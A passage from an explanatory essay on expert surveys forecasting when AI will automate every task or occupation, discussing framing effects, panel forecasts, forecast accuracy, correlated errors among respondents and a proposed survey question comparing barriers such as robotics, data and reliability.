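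The most likely explanation is a framing effect, in which the wording or context of a question changes people's answers. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated, so they probably had a very hard job in mind when they reached the main question. "Every task" is more abstract and may suggest test problems instead of a midwife's working day. The question about tasks also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They could test whether the examples contribute to it by asking some respondents about occupations without them.

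A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50%, while the other half gave the chance that the technology would exist by certain times, such as 20 years ahead. The first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date combines both groups' answers.

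A newer survey, taken in December 2024, did not come out until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
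| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates, because a bias that stays the same across surveys mostly cancels out. The forecast date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 18 years over the next two years. In the 2023 survey, even the group whose question wording drew later dates gave an earlier date than all respondents combined had given in 2022.

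Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area covered 40% of the distance in eight years, the other 60% would take 12 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far below the 93 years they gave for every occupation. This supports the earlier date a little, though it assumes that the remaining distance is no harder to cover than the rest.

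AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of one year. It pools the 2023 questions about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year range summarises the responses more fairly than "2047" does. Some of the answers also look like rough impressions. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 10% chance in 50 years, a 50% chance in 100 and a 90% chance in 200.

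### Panels that return to the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel that regularly answers new questions about AI. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public make specific numerical forecasts, and the institute later measures their accuracy. AI Impacts' best-known questions, by contrast, are about machines doing every task or every occupation, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

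The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 2047. The experts' two figures imply roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

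The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI Impacts' "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so it is harder in that respect, yet its respondents put it at 2042. No consistent opinion about robotics could produce both results. The date seems to depend more on who is asked and how the question is worded than on whether physical work is included.

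Averages also hide how much the panel's members disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question on whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

Portfolio reports that the panel's experts also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% in the public's median forecast. The experts' figure is at least five times the 0.5% to 3.5% that Narayanan cited for an earlier period. An expert could give a low figure because they expect the technology to disappoint or employers to adopt it slowly, so the forecasts provide little evidence about which barrier matters.

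Conditional questions can separate barriers much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. They evidently consider the difficulty of long research projects a real barrier, but think something else would probably prevent the acceleration even if AI overcame it.

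### Which forecasts were too late and which too early

Forecasts of test scores have often been too low. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted how AI would do on several measures by the end of 2025. During those weeks, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement.

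The question about Millennium Prize problems may be another case. If mathematicians confirm that OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, AI will have met the deadline 14 years early. About a year before that, a quarter of the experts put the chance of meeting it at only 30%.

Other forecasts came to look too early. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, later respondents expected 15 to take longer than the original respondents had thought. This shows that experts became less optimistic about those tasks, but it doesn't show that the first group was wrong. AI Impacts also kept tasks on the list even if AI had arguably done them already, and respondents who were asked how many years remained could not easily answer that a task was finished. Company leaders have made better-documented forecasts that were too optimistic, such as their failed predictions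 about driverless cars.

Vague forecasts are hard to score. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying AGI "could come as early as 2026". Some researchers would say it did and most would disagree, but because he said "could", the forecast would not be wrong in either case.

Accurate short-term forecasts do not show whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI found that, in predictions for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what they will mean for research laboratories and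 ordinary workplaces.

This pattern resembles the disagreement about barriers. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tasks with checkable answers, and they have sometimes been much too hopeful about jobs in the physical world. But forecasts about benchmarks can be checked within months, while forecasts about house wiring and surgery may take decades to check. The known errors therefore come mostly from the areas where AI improves fastest, so it would be a mistake to assume that every forecast is too cautious by the same amount.

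### Thousands of answers with shared errors

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who did not.

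How AI Impacts finds its respondents probably matters more. It invites people who publish at leading conferences, and according to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think the leading AI companies are underrepresented because they now publish less. People at these companies, who see the newest models first, are therefore less likely to be invited.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI, may lack general forecasting skills and knowledge of the non-technical influences on the field. In all three surveys they compare, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Both groups had access to the same papers, so something other than the published evidence was affecting their answers.

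A large sample can't remove errors that everyone shares. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n respondents are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,778 respondents of 2023 are worth ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, but researchers read the same papers and react to the same news. The largest recent change in the forecasts, 13 years, came between mid-2022 and late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

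Incentives can also push many answers in the same direction, even when people answer honestly. Fortune notes that company leaders' predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Academics who have spent their careers on symbolic reasoning or new architectures also have a reason to think that AGI will need them. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their research.

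### A question that would compare the barriers

The 76%, the dates and the panel's forecasts all come from questions that did not ask experts to rank robotics, data and reliability against one another. Asking for a simple ranking would be a poor approach anyway, because robotics is a field, data is an input, and reliability is a property of the finished system. An expert who thinks more data would make robots reliable could rank any of the three first.

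A better question would remove one obstacle at a time and ask how much difference that makes, much like the pilot study on research projects. It might read:

> Imagine that researchers completely solve one of the problems below on 1 January 2028, while everything else develops as you would otherwise expect. How many years sooner would AI be able to do 90% of today's paid working hours as well and as cheaply as people?

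Respondents would give a number for each of these:

- Robot bodies and hands as capable and durable as a person's
- As much training data as developers want, for any skill
- Mistakes and breaches of instructions no more frequent than a careful professional's
- Lasting improvement from experience after deployment
- Another problem, which the respondent names

The same people should then answer the question again for cognitive work only. If they say better robot bodies matter a great deal for all work but hardly at all for cognitive work, they are at least reading the question as intended. A large effect on cognitive work would be surprising and worth following up in interviews.

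They should also give numbers for solving some pairs of problems together. An expert might think that better robot bodies alone would save one year, unlimited data alone two years, and both together nine. Ranking data above bodies would then be misleading, because each is of little use without the other.

The survey could test for framing effects by varying the order of the list and by asking half the respondents for probabilities for fixed years. A few questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how often a household robot will succeed in unfamiliar homes, would help show whose judgement deserves more weight. The organisers should recruit equal numbers of roboticists, language-model researchers and people who use AI at work, then publish each group's answers separately. If each group names the problem it works on as the greatest barrier, the results will reflect the respondents'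 occupations more than the barriers.
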